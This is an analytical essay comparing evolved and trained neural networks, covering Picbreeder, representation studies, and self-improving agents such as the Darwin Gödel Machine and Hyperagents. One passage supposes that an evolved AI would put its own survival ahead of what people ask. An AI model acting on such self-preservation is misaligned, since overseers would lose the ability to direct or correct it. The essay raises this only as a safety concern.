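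Computing power becomes useful once a remedy is in place. Enhanced POET slowed down after 30,000 rounds because the courses had become harder and each robot needed more practice. Faster machines would help with that, but not once there were no new courses left to cross. Larger worlds made foraging more reliable in the experiments by Bejjani and colleagues, so scale has some value of its own. In Hash Chemistry, however, a larger grid mostly gave one giant room to take over.

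If a run only needs more time, its curve should still be rising when it ends, even if slowly. The original POET's curve was flat for most of the experiment, and on the smaller Hash Chemistry grids organisms were about the same size late in the run as near the start. Those curves suggest a limit that more time won't remove, though they don't prove it. However, some runs on the larger grids also stayed flat for thousands of steps before a rare event led to the giant, and life on Earth was single-celled for most of its history. Someone with a very large budget could reasonably gamble on such an event, but the evidence so far favours spending the money on making the world richer before making it bigger.

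## Would an evolved intelligence differ from a trained one?

The fourth premise of the argument for artificial life is that an intelligence evolved in a rich enough artificial world would differ from trained networks in valuable ways. Advocates can mean at least three things by this.

People who say an evolved intelligence would differ from a trained one may mean that it could do things no trained system can. They may mean that its internal organisation would be different, even if it did the same things. For example, a pupil who understands multiplication and one who has memorised the tables both answer that seven eights are 56, but only the first can work out seven times 83. Or they may mean that it would have different drives or concepts, so that it pursued things people don't care about or sorted the world into categories people have no words for.

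An evolved intelligence could differ from a trained one in its abilities, its internal organisation or its drives, and evidence for one of these differences isn't evidence for the others. A pocket calculator, for example, does arithmetic very differently from a person but has no drives. There is little evidence yet of new abilities, because the best evolved agents forage or calculate short polynomials, and trained networks can do both. Most of the useful evidence is about internal organisation.

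### Learning from people

According to the Communications of the ACM article *In Pursuit of an Artificial Brain*, a basic limitation of AI is that it "largely mirrors human thinking", because machine learning extracts its information from the existing world. Sebastian Nowozin, then a researcher at Microsoft, says in the article that humans are the only highly intelligent organism we know, so researchers have nothing else to work with. The limitation seems to apply especially to LLMs, which learn from text that people wrote, in categories that people find useful. A creature that evolved in a simulated world would never have seen that text, so its concepts needn't resemble ours.

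Clune expects even separate runs of the same AI-generating algorithm to produce different kinds of intelligence, including "alien cultures". Researchers could also tell the algorithm to look for kinds of mind that earlier runs had not produced. He values this variety partly for what it could teach science. The biologist John Maynard Smith wrote that people have been able to study only one evolving system, and that finding general rules about evolution will require studying artificial ones. Clune thinks the same is true of intelligence, because with only one highly intelligent species to study, nobody can tell which features of the human mind every intelligence needs and which are accidents of our history.

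This is a good reason to want evolved minds to study, but the prediction that they would be alien conflates the data a system learns from with the method that shapes it. LLMs resemble people because they learn from human text, and gradient descent contributes little to the resemblance. AlphaZero also learned by gradient descent, but without human games to imitate. Clune's algorithms may use gradients too.

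Christoph Adami, one of Avida's creators, says "We don't understand the brains that we create" about the artificial brains evolved in his laboratory. Their circuits don't follow the design rules that human engineers use. The same is true of LLMs, whose circuits nobody designed and researchers only partly understand. Adami's remark therefore separates evolved systems from engineered ones but doesn't show how they differ from trained ones. A better test would compare an evolved network with a trained network that does exactly the same job.

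### Breeding pictures

The best available comparison of evolved and trained networks is in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025). Its evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose one or more parents from 15 images. The site then copied and mutated the networks that had drawn them, mixing the networks if there were several parents, and showed the offspring. Visitors could publish pictures they liked, and others could continue breeding from them. Nobody set a target, so if an egg happened to turn into something like a teapot, the visitor was free to pursue the teapot. Almost all possible networks of this kind draw meaningless blobs, but visitors found thousands of interesting images.

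The network behind each picture is a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. For each pixel it takes in the horizontal position x, the vertical position y and the distance from the centre, and it gives out a hue, a saturation and a brightness. Running it once for every pixel draws the whole picture. Its nodes use a mixture of functions, including sines and this bell-shaped curve:

G(x) = 2e^(−x²) − 1

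With the centre of the picture at x = 0, G is about 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so anything the network computes from G(x) and y alone looks the same on the left and the right. A single node that computes G early in the network can make the whole picture symmetrical. Picbreeder used a version of NEAT, so its networks grew as visitors bred them.

CPPNs are convenient for this research because they can be inspected completely. The picture a CPPN produces shows its output for every possible input, and researchers can draw the output of each hidden node the same way. LLMs have far too many possible inputs for anyone to do this.

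### Two skulls

One of Picbreeder's best-known images is a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull's network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a second network with the same layers and mixture of functions random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to match the colour of every pixel. Training took 100,000 steps, each using the whole image of 256 by 256 pixels. The second network learned to draw what looks like the same skull.

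The two networks are very different inside. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the end. Separate nodes correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the network contains only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network is a patchwork of irregular, finely detailed patterns, and the two sides of the picture don't match until the output layer, which comes after 12 others.

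Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organisation a unified factored representation. It is unified because one mechanism handles each regularity, such as symmetry, and factored because features that can vary independently have separate mechanisms. They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because it handles the left and right sides of the skull separately, although one mechanism could have handled both, and entangled because its mechanisms interfere with one another.

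The researchers then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight changes how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink, and the picture still looks like a skull. In the evolved apple network, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, changing a weight distorts the picture and almost always breaks its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose examples that showed both networks at their best, and published the complete set so others could check their choice.

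This could matter a great deal for further learning, because training and mutation both work by making small changes to weights. If most small changes to a skull produce another plausible skull, a search can easily find new faces, but if most of them wreck the picture, learning anything new will be slow and will damage what the network already does. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect that fractured organisation contributes to deep learning's trouble with continual learning. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from changing the networks' weights, not from a test in which both networks had to learn a new picture.

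They tested several other explanations for the contrast. One was that the trained network's order might be spread over combinations of nodes, so that no single node reveals it. To check, they used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the combinations that account for most of the variation. These looked slightly tidier than the single nodes but nowhere near as tidy as the evolved network. When they varied random combinations of weights, the evolved skull still changed in sensible ways, while the trained one lost its shape. The unusual mixture of functions didn't explain the contrast either, since networks built only from ReLU, a standard function in deep learning, had the same problem. Picbreeder's butterfly and apple gave the same result as the skull.

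### Was it evolution that made the difference?

The evolved and trained networks clearly differ, but Kumar and colleagues attribute this mostly to the pursuit of a single fixed objective. They don't conclude that evolution is better than gradient descent. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, and something like a face came later, still long before the picture was recognisable as a skull. Each later picture inherited the symmetry and built on it. Gradient descent optimised directly for the skull, and nothing made it find symmetry first.

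An experiment that Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley published in 2011 supports this explanation. They used NEAT to evolve networks towards Picbreeder images as fixed targets, with no people choosing along the way. The resulting networks had many more nodes and links than the originals, which suggests that they were fractured too. So evolution can also produce disorder when it has a target. The evidence favours searching without a fixed target, but it does little to show whether mutation is better than gradients.

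The task is also a toy problem, since each network draws only one picture. The trained network didn't need to represent symmetry internally as long as every pixel came out right. For a network that had to draw a trillion different skulls, representing symmetry once might be much easier than learning each side separately. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it for others to test.

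People chose the parents in every generation of Picbreeder, so it isn't artificial life without a designer. People find symmetry attractive, which probably helps explain why it appeared so early and lasted. Human taste may also explain why the weights of the evolved networks control features that people have names for, such as a mouth or a stem. A later project, *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), replaced the people with vision-language models, but those models learned from human data.

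The experiment therefore supports the case for alien minds less than it seems to. It shows that a network with a different history can have a better internal organisation, but people can understand the evolved network, unlike the trained one, which looks alien.

### Getting the same order from gradient descent

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined whether gradient descent would do better with a more suitable network. Kumar and colleagues had tried training on the skull's original, sparse wiring, but all three attempts got stuck before reproducing the picture. Do, Shah and colleagues kept the wiring and some of the evolved weights, reset the other weights and trained the network again. Many of the hidden patterns then came out symmetrical, though the network was less orderly than Picbreeder's.

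They also found a method that doesn't need evolved wiring. It trains a densely connected network, removes nodes whose patterns nearly duplicate those of others in the same layer, retrains the rest, and repeats. In one case this cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343. To measure order, they changed each remaining weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. A network's score is the share of weights that pass this test. Networks cut to the same size with three standard pruning methods scored zero, while networks cut with the new method always scored above zero.

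The improvement is fragile. Scores fell quickly when the network had a few layers too many or too few, and the best depth was different for each picture. When a single network had to draw three pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple), the order disappeared. This is some evidence against the idea that more data would fix the problem, although these pictures have less in common than three skulls would. The theory offered to explain these results is weaker than the experiments. According to the theory, almost every solution is orderly at the ideal size, but its own formula gives a share of about 0.3% for a task with three parts.

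In November 2026 Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, in *Are UFOs Real?*, presented a more general remedy, which adds a term to the training objective:

total loss = task error + λ × compression error

The compression error comes from a small helper network, which compresses the pattern that a hidden node produces over the whole picture into two numbers and then rebuilds the pattern from them. The helper rebuilds smooth or symmetrical patterns more accurately than irregular ones, so the main network can lower its total loss by making its hidden patterns more regular. λ sets the weight of this error in the total loss. It is zero for the first 1,000 steps, which gives the main network time to start learning the picture. The helper also learns, but only from the quarter of each pattern that it already rebuilds best. If it learned from the whole pattern, it might become better at rebuilding irregular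 patterns, and the error would then no longer penalize them.

With this extra term, gradient descent produced networks that drew Picbreeder's butterfly using much more regular and symmetrical hidden patterns. These networks still differed from the evolved one. One had many nearly identical nodes, and another repeated the butterfly's outline over and over. Both drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than an ordinary trained network did. Sheppard and colleagues, who judged the order by eye, acknowledge that the method doesn't always work and that the random starting weights affect how orderly the result is.

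In their second test, a small transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, learned to divide numbers modulo 97. In this arithmetic, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The network trained on half of the 9,312 such problems. Networks usually memorise the training half quickly but get the other half wrong for a long time, then rather suddenly start getting it right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

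With weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, the typical network needed 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen half. The best version of the helper reduced this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the helper reduced it from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, though two of the eight runs never succeeded. These figures leave out the work of training the helper, so the saving in computing is smaller than the step counts suggest. Even so, the test shows that encouraging regular patterns can help a network learn a general rule, which the pictures alone could not show.

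Together these results considerably weaken the case for evolution. Orderly internal organisation was the best-documented advantage of an evolved network, and gradient descent can now produce something similar by adding another objective, so having an objective doesn't rule out good organisation. Stanley and Joel Lehman, two of the best-known critics of objectives, co-wrote both the skull paper and this one. Picbreeder provided an example of what a well-organised network looks like, and deep learning researchers are now trying to copy it. The fifth premise of the argument for artificial life is that deep learning won't absorb such gains, but here it has begun to, at least in very small networks.

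Nobody knows how fractured today's large models are. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate ways of counting them. GPT-4 got both right, but they argue that a model can stop making visible errors and still be fractured underneath, as the trained skull network was. This is possible, but it makes their hypothesis hard to test from models' behavior.

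They also expected the damage to be worst at the frontiers of knowledge, where there is least data. Trained models solved open problems in mathematics in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a severe version of that prediction. Sheppard and colleagues find the evidence about LLMs contradictory. Studies have found orderly structures inside them for colours and days of the week, but GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well when researchers reworded them without changing their meaning.

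### Do separate systems end up alike?

If there are only a few good ways to represent the world, an evolved intelligence and a trained one might end up similar however they began. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are already converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

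In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) reexamined the evidence using 1,024 pictures with matching text. They gave the pictures to vision models and the text to language models, and compared 204 pairs. For each item, one of their measures counts how many of the ten other items represented most similarly to it are the same in both models. Unrelated models would share about 1% of these ten by chance (10 in 1,023).

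Other measures compare the whole arrangement of the items, and these turned out to be misleading. They tend to rise as networks get wider, even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other, and deeper models have more chances of a lucky match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items many times so that pictures and texts no longer matched. They found the score τ that only about 5% of shuffles exceeded by chance, and rescaled the real score s:

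corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if that is negative

If the threshold is 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 shrinks to 0.17.

More capable language models had seemed to match the vision models more closely. After the correction, the correlation between capability and similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of the whole arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure of nearest neighbours. So as language models improve, they increasingly match vision models in which things they represent as alike, but not in how far apart they place them or in the overall arrangement. This is still a striking similarity between systems trained on text and systems trained on pictures.

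Researchers differ in how they interpret the evidence that models' internal representations converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls this evidence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that two models can have similar internal structures without representing the same things.

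Whether an evolved intelligence would resemble trained networks depends partly on why those networks converge on similar representations. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) discusses two possible causes. One is that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, in which case a network that evolved by mutation might not converge with the rest. The other is that each network builds a model of the same world, which an evolved creature in that world would probably do too. The network's design also matters. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), systems that learned to predict what happens next became more alike if they used vision models based on transformers, while one that used a ResNet, an older design, remained different.

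All the artificial networks in these comparisons were trained, so the best available example of an evolved system is the brain. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reviews earlier research that found systematic correspondences between stages of processing in the cortex and layers of trained networks. The paper looks for a geometry that different people's brains share, and it works directly from brain recordings to avoid imposing an AI model's structure on them. The cortex evolved independently of deep learning, so the correspondences suggest that an evolved system and a trained one can organise the same information in similar ways. The comparison is imperfect, though, because brains also learn during a lifetime, and networks learn much of what they know from pictures and text that people made.

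Animals provide similar evidence, since eyes and problem-solving evolved separately in several lineages. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) speculate that living and artificial systems may face overlapping problems with relatively few workable solutions. They also acknowledge that similarities between AI models may simply come from shared data and designs.

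Crows and octopuses, however, live on the same planet and under the same physical laws. An agent on a simulated beach made of square cells, with four directions and no weather, faces different problems and may need different concepts. Its world might therefore give it a novel kind of mind, but a network trained by gradient descent in the same world might well develop the same concepts.

Most evolved agents are small neural networks, including Channon's creatures, the robots in POET and the foragers that Bejjani and colleagues studied. For the robots and the foragers, evolution or an evolution strategy only sets the weights of a fixed network, and a trained network could have the same weights. Judging by the skulls, the two methods may still tend to find different ones. We could test this directly by evolving one network and training another in the same simulated world, then comparing what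 their nodes respond to. This should be feasible with networks of 25,000 weights, and we would learn more about evolved minds from it than from further comparisons between trained models.

### What living things can do

Pezzulo and Levin make a broader case for learning from life, including life without a brain. They start from a definition of intelligence attributed to the psychologist William James, the ability to reach a fixed goal by variable means. For example, tadpoles with eyes grafted onto their tails can learn visual tasks, although the eyes connect to the spinal cord instead of the brain. A newt's kidney tubule normally consists of a ring of eight to ten cells, but if experimenters make the cells enormous, a single cell bends round on itself and forms the same tube by a different mechanism. Neither animal's ancestors had faced such a problem, and there was no time for new mutations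 to solve it.

They derive five design principles from such cases:

1. Autonomy at every scale. Cells, organs and whole animals each pursue goals of their own.
2. Growth by self-assembly, from parts that are already active.
3. Continuous rebuilding of abilities as the body and its surroundings change.
4. Use of the body and of physical constraints to solve problems.
5. Constant signalling, which lets parts organise themselves and lets the goals of the whole steer the parts.

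Pezzulo and Levin conclude that the flexibility of living things, and their ability to keep learning and find new goals, are "largely unparalleled in current AI systems". (They disclose that a company seeking to work in bio-inspired AI sponsors research in Levin's laboratory.) As of the end of 2026, the claim about flexibility is too strong, because trained models can work out the rules of most ARC-AGI-3 environments. Years earlier, according to Communications of the ACM, Clune's team had robots that adapted to damage within a minute or two. The claim about learning and goals is fairer, because a released model's weights are frozen and people still give it most of its tasks.

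Artificial life wouldn't necessarily do better. Natural evolution produced organisms with all five properties, but simulated evolution has produced very little like them. The agents on the simulated beach can't grow, repair themselves or learn. Engineers could also build some of these principles into a robot without evolving anything, and Pezzulo and Levin discuss how to combine them with existing AI. They argue mainly for engineering inspired by life, which could use gradient descent as readily as mutation.

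The case for a real difference is stronger for drives. A bacterium swims straight while conditions are good and changes direction more often when they get worse. It does this because the behavior helped its ancestors survive, not because anyone gave it the goal of finding food. The foragers on the simulated beach go back to the water for the same reason. A trained model gets its objective from its developers, and any human concerns it has come from human text. An intelligent descendant of those foragers would probably put its own survival and reproduction ahead of anything people asked of it, which raises safety questions.

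Even this difference isn't unique to evolution, since developers could reward a trained agent for staying alive. Such drives wouldn't be very alien either, because people share thirst, hunger and self-preservation with almost every other animal. An evolved machine's concepts would be more likely to surprise us than its drives, but only if its world were very unlike ours.

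## Combining evolution with large models, and who pays for each route

Many researchers now combine evolution with gradient descent by using a large pretrained model inside an evolutionary process. The model can generate mutations, pick out interesting results, or control the creatures in a simulated world. These uses bring human knowledge into the system at different points, so they leave different amounts for evolution to discover.

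### A model that writes the mutations

A random change to a computer program usually breaks it, which is why Ray had to design a special language for Tierra. An LLM has learned from a lot of working code, so it can propose changes that make sense. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this ability in *Darwin Gödel Machine* to evolve coding agents, each of which is an LLM together with ordinary software that gives it instructions, tools and a way of working.

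The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change instead. It starts with one simple agent and repeats this cycle:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours those with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
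2. The parent examines the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents' improvements included better editing tools and a form of peer review. The system did worse when each new agent replaced the last, which supports the old idea from open-endedness research that a mediocre design can lead to a good one.

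In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), evolution changed only the software around the LLM, whose weights stayed frozen. The benchmark serves as an objective, so the DGM is an evolutionary algorithm rather than an ecological simulation. A network trained by gradient descent generated all its mutations.

The DGM could not alter the built-in procedure for choosing what an agent should improve next. This hardly matters for programming, since an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing itself. But an agent that learned to write better poems would be no better at rewriting its own code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore joined two agents in one program, one that does the task and another that edits the whole program, including itself.

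The researchers ran this system five times, for 100 rounds each, on two tasks at once. It had to predict whether conferences had accepted particular AI papers, and write reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. On papers held back for testing, the median score rose from zero to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an existing hand-made reviewer. The starting agent scored zero because it answered in the wrong format, so that score understates its ability. When the researchers froze the original editing agent, the median stayed at zero. It also stayed at zero without an archive, although at least one of those runs did much better. A DGM that people had adapted to the task by hand scored 0.59. The new system scored higher without that hand-tuning, but the difference was not statistically significant.

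To test whether the editing agent had learned anything general, the researchers moved it to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds it produced a grader that scored 0.62, while the original editing agent typically made no progress. It had also given itself a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had worked. This looks like real progress in its ability to make improvements, although here too the starting grader had failed because of its format, and part of the advantage may have been knowing how to fix that.

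The head start from transferred agents also faded. When the researchers let both parts keep evolving for 200 rounds, systems that began with those agents reached 0.64 and those that began from scratch reached 0.61, too close to tell apart. On programming, the new design gained about as much as the DGM had. The researchers acknowledge that they have not demonstrated improvement that speeds itself up, and people still set the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents.

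Others are varying the design. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of whole clades, each made up of an agent and all its descendants. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Yu, Gong and colleagues used two LLM agents to write optimisation programs in which a neural network steers an evolutionary search. One of the agents edits both itself and its partner. The best programs outperformed human designs on three classes of problem, and it would be hard to say whether evolution or deep learning was responsible.

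### A model that judges what is interesting

A search through simulated worlds produces far too many for a person to watch, but a vision-language model can help select which ones to keep. One such model, CLIP, turns any picture or phrase into a long list of numbers, and a picture and a phrase that describes it get similar lists. To compare two lists, researchers treat them as arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

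In 2024 Akarsh Kumar, who later led the study of the two skulls, introduced a method based on this with several colleagues, called Automated Search for Artificial Life (ASAL). A person describes something in words, and the method looks for a simulation that resembles it. Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, added a second model that chooses what to look for next. Their simulated world was Lenia, a smooth relative of the Game of Life in which soft-edged patterns grow, move and dissolve. The search works like this:

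1. A person supplies the first phrase, such as "a caterpillar".
2. An evolution strategy tries out many settings of Lenia's rules and starting pattern. It runs each for 256 steps and moves towards the settings whose pictures CLIP rates as closest to the phrase. This takes 2,000 rounds.
3. Gemma-3, a small model from Google, watches a video of the best result and proposes a new phrase. Its instructions ask for something bold and unlike what came before.
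4. The search resumes from the best settings so far, with the new phrase as its target.

Each run went through eight phrases. To measure novelty, Baid and colleagues compared every frame of a simulation with all the earlier frames:

novelty = 1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier frame)

A frame whose closest match has a similarity of 0.95 gets a novelty score of 0.05, which was about the average in these experiments. When each search targeted only the newest phrase, novelty rose between the first and last simulation in seven of nine runs. The average increase was 0.009, with a standard error of 0.004, which is weak evidence of improvement. When the search had to match the whole sequence of phrases in order, the stages followed a more sensible progression, but the change in novelty was indistinguishable from zero.

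Gemma-3's own biases were also a problem. After a run that began with "a pepperoni pizza", it proposed "pulsating bioluminescence". In a run that began with "a flower", its last four phrases all used the word "fragment". Baid and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate pictures like Lenia's with biology, and suggest that a larger model might do better.

In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) let LLMs invent the goals but used behaviour to decide which goals survive. Each member of their population is a pair: a short program that awards points, and a policy (a way of acting) trained by reinforcement learning to earn them. The system scores every policy under every reward program. A pair survives only if its policy outscores every other policy, and random behaviour, under its own reward program. If a policy trained to hop runs faster than the one trained to run,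 the running pair is removed, because training on the hopping goal was a better way to learn running. One LLM studies the table of scores and describes what kind of goal is missing, and another writes a goal of that kind as code.

Bolouri and colleagues tested this in a card-handling game and on three simulated machines, including a one-legged hopper. By the end, behaviour was 1.8 times as diverse as in a version without the LLM that studies the table, and 2.5 times as diverse as when an LLM wrote each goal independently. On ten unfamiliar card tasks, a controller trained for 10,000 episodes to switch among 15 of the old policies usually beat policies trained from scratch for 20,000. This result is more convincing than the one from Lenia, but the runs lasted only 6 or 15 generations, far too few to tell whether the variety would keep growing.

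### Models as inhabitants

The most literal way to combine the two fields is to make LLMs the creatures in a simulated world. *TerraLingua* does this on a 50-by-50 grid that starts with 20 agents, all controlled by copies of the same LLM. Agents gain energy by eating and use some at every step. They die when their energy runs out or after 100 steps, whichever comes first. They can send messages, give energy to a neighbour or steal it, and reproduce. A child inherits its parent's personality, a set of numbers for traits such as openness and dominance, with random changes. Agents can also leave written notes that others can read, edit or destroy long after the writer has died.

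Only the personalities evolve in the biological sense, since the LLM's weights never change. Anything else that a population learns has to survive in its notes. The researchers ran each version of the world five times, for up to 3,000 steps. These are the averages they report for six of the eight versions:

| Version of the world | Survival of the population (steps) | Notes written per agent |
|---|---|---|
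| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents cannot read existing notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Instructions give only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Agents remember 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food, and memory of 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |
| Instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.6 |

Agents that were encouraged to be creative wrote a great deal, neglected to eat or have children, and soon died out. In the standard world, notes built on earlier notes in chains, the longest of which averaged 175 notes. Some chains developed into detailed schemes for sharing energy. The researchers see this as cumulative culture, and by that measure it was. But the populations that couldn't read any notes lasted the longest. The researchers suggest that those agents had less to think about, but whatever the reason, there is no sign here that culture helped a population survive.

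A separate LLM scored each note for novelty and gave most of them zero. In the standard world, about one note in 500 reached the top band. The notes read much like human office correspondence, with greetings, lists of food sources and guides to collaboration, though one conflict produced a "freedom manifesto". The agents were strikingly cooperative, which the researchers attribute to the way developers train LLMs to behave.

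*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated world with the internet. The researchers gave six LLM agents long-term memories, online accounts and a starting balance of $600. Every call to the model cost money, and an agent that ran out of money counted as dead. Over about twelve weeks, the agents published essays, composed more than a thousand pieces of music and devised a system for vouching for one another's identity. None earned enough to cover its costs, so the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent called sami, which was the first money any of the agents had earned without being set a task.

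The agents became much more active on their own initiative during the experiment, but the researchers also rewrote their instructions, removing a passage that told the agents they had no goals of their own and describing them as artificial life. Masumori and colleagues say they can't cleanly separate the effect of the new wording from anything that emerged by itself. The agents also don't reproduce, so they can't evolve by selection. A more solid finding is that LLMs can competently solve problems they are given but are much worse at finding the problems they would need to solve to keep themselves going. METR's researchers saw a similar weakness when they asked models to invent useful evaluations.

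### Picbreeder without the people

Picbreeder, the website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites, allows a direct comparison of people and models as guides for evolution. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* rebuilt the site and replaced the visitors with agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the start of a session, an agent looks at 100 published pictures and either picks one to develop or starts from scratch. It chooses parents from 15 candidates in each of 20 generations, then publishes one picture with a title. Other copies of the model rate the published pictures from 1 to 5. Each experiment had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated it six times.

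They compared the resulting archives with the human one on four measures. Recognisability is how closely the best match in the archive resembles each of 1,824 common nouns. Visual variety is how far apart the pictures lie in a vision model's representation, and variety of meaning is the same measure for one-sentence captions that a model wrote for them. Tree balance is higher when new pictures descend from many different ancestors rather than mostly from a few.

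| Who chose | Recognisability | Visual variety | Variety of meaning | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Agents, standard version | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Agents, a quarter of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Agents with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Chance alone | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

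The standard agents produced more recognisable pictures than chance did, but hardly more varied ones. They kept returning to the same few subjects and published dozens of near-copies of foxes and fishbones. When they could see more of their own past choices, several archives filled with soda cans viewed from above. A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse than its predecessor and produced mushrooms over and over.

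Giving the agents different personalities helped most. One might act like "a meticulous watchmaker", and another might look for the yellow of a lemon rind. With 1,000 personalities, the agents' archive matched the human one for variety of meaning. However, this result overstates the agents' variety. In the archives with many personalities, 10 to 20% of the pictures were noisy, mostly grey patterns that nobody could interpret, and the captioning model apparently described them in many different ways.

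People also took bigger steps than the agents. One human line of descent went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. The agents reached a car by way of an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that took part in the study, offers an explanation in its summary, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026). It says people recognise when a lucky accident is worth pursuing, refine it, and then leap to something else, while the agents tend to get trapped in whatever they have found.

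That explanation may be right, but the comparison wasn't quite fair. Sakana AI says that the agents had no explicit definition of progress, yet the instructions printed in the paper included the sentence "Your goal is to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects." The original visitors could follow whatever they liked. The agents' goal favors refining a fox over pursuing a strange shape for its own sake, so the wording could account for some of their caution. Rerunning the experiment without that sentence would test this, but a run as long as the human archive costs about $10,000, and the team has already spent about $150,000 on calls to Gemini.

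One of the agents' pictures was a skull, so we can compare its network with the two skull networks that Kumar and colleagues had examined. Small changes to its weights altered the picture smoothly and mostly left it a skull, which was not true of the network trained by gradient descent. But no single weight opened the mouth or closed an eye, as single weights did in the network that people had bred. This hints that undirected breeding can give a network some of its internal order without human guidance. The evidence is weak because the agents' skull was cruder than the other two, and its network's wiring had grown as it evolved, while the trained network's wiring was fixed.

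### The case for hybrids as the road to superhuman AI

Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that systems of this general kind will lead to superhuman AI. They reason that a superhuman intelligence can do a wide range of things that no person can, so it must keep finding solutions that are new to people. If it is to be useful and safe, people must also be able to learn from what it finds. They define a system as open-ended if it meets both conditions.

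They doubt that more training data would make a language model open-ended. People seldom record how they made a discovery, including the false starts, so the data contains many discoveries but few examples of the process. A system would do better to learn the process as scientists do, by making guesses and testing them against evidence.

Earlier open-ended systems could do this only in narrow domains. AlphaGo's discoveries were all about Go. AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, began to produce fewer surprises after about a month. Hughes and colleagues think foundation models (models trained on broad data, such as LLMs) can supply the missing breadth and a sense of what people find interesting. They describe four overlapping ways to combine foundation models with open-endedness: reinforcement learning, models that evaluate and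 improve themselves, models that generate their own tasks, and evolutionary algorithms in which LLMs do the mutating and selecting. They wrote in 2024 that such systems might be only a few steps away.

Their forecast that gains from scaling up on passively collected data would soon level off has not held up so far, since Pachocki's figures for OpenAI's models and Kaplan's curve for Anthropic's both show pretraining loss still falling in 2026. They were more accurate about reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress. But training a model on mathematics problems chosen by people isn't open-ended, and it draws little on artificial life. The argument from definition also has a gap. A superhuman machine would have to be good at discovery, but that doesn't make open-endedness the best goal when building one, since it might emerge late as a by-product of other abilities.

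### Borrowed concepts

Artificial life researchers set out to study "life as it could be", but an LLM's information about life comes mainly from human descriptions. If an LLM writes the mutations or selects the winners, the results may lose the strangeness that made evolution attractive. The experiments give this objection considerable support. Gemma-3 interpreted everything in biological terms, TerraLingua's agents produced memo-like documents, and the Picbreeder agents bred images of foxes.

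Hughes and colleagues would not regard all of this as a loss. Nearly everything new in a large space of possibilities is dull, and they consider finding what is both new and interesting to people one of the main obstacles the field has faced. A model that has learned what interests people makes the search manageable. This is a good answer if "better" means faster or more useful, but not for someone who wants minds unlike ours, because human interests still guide the search.

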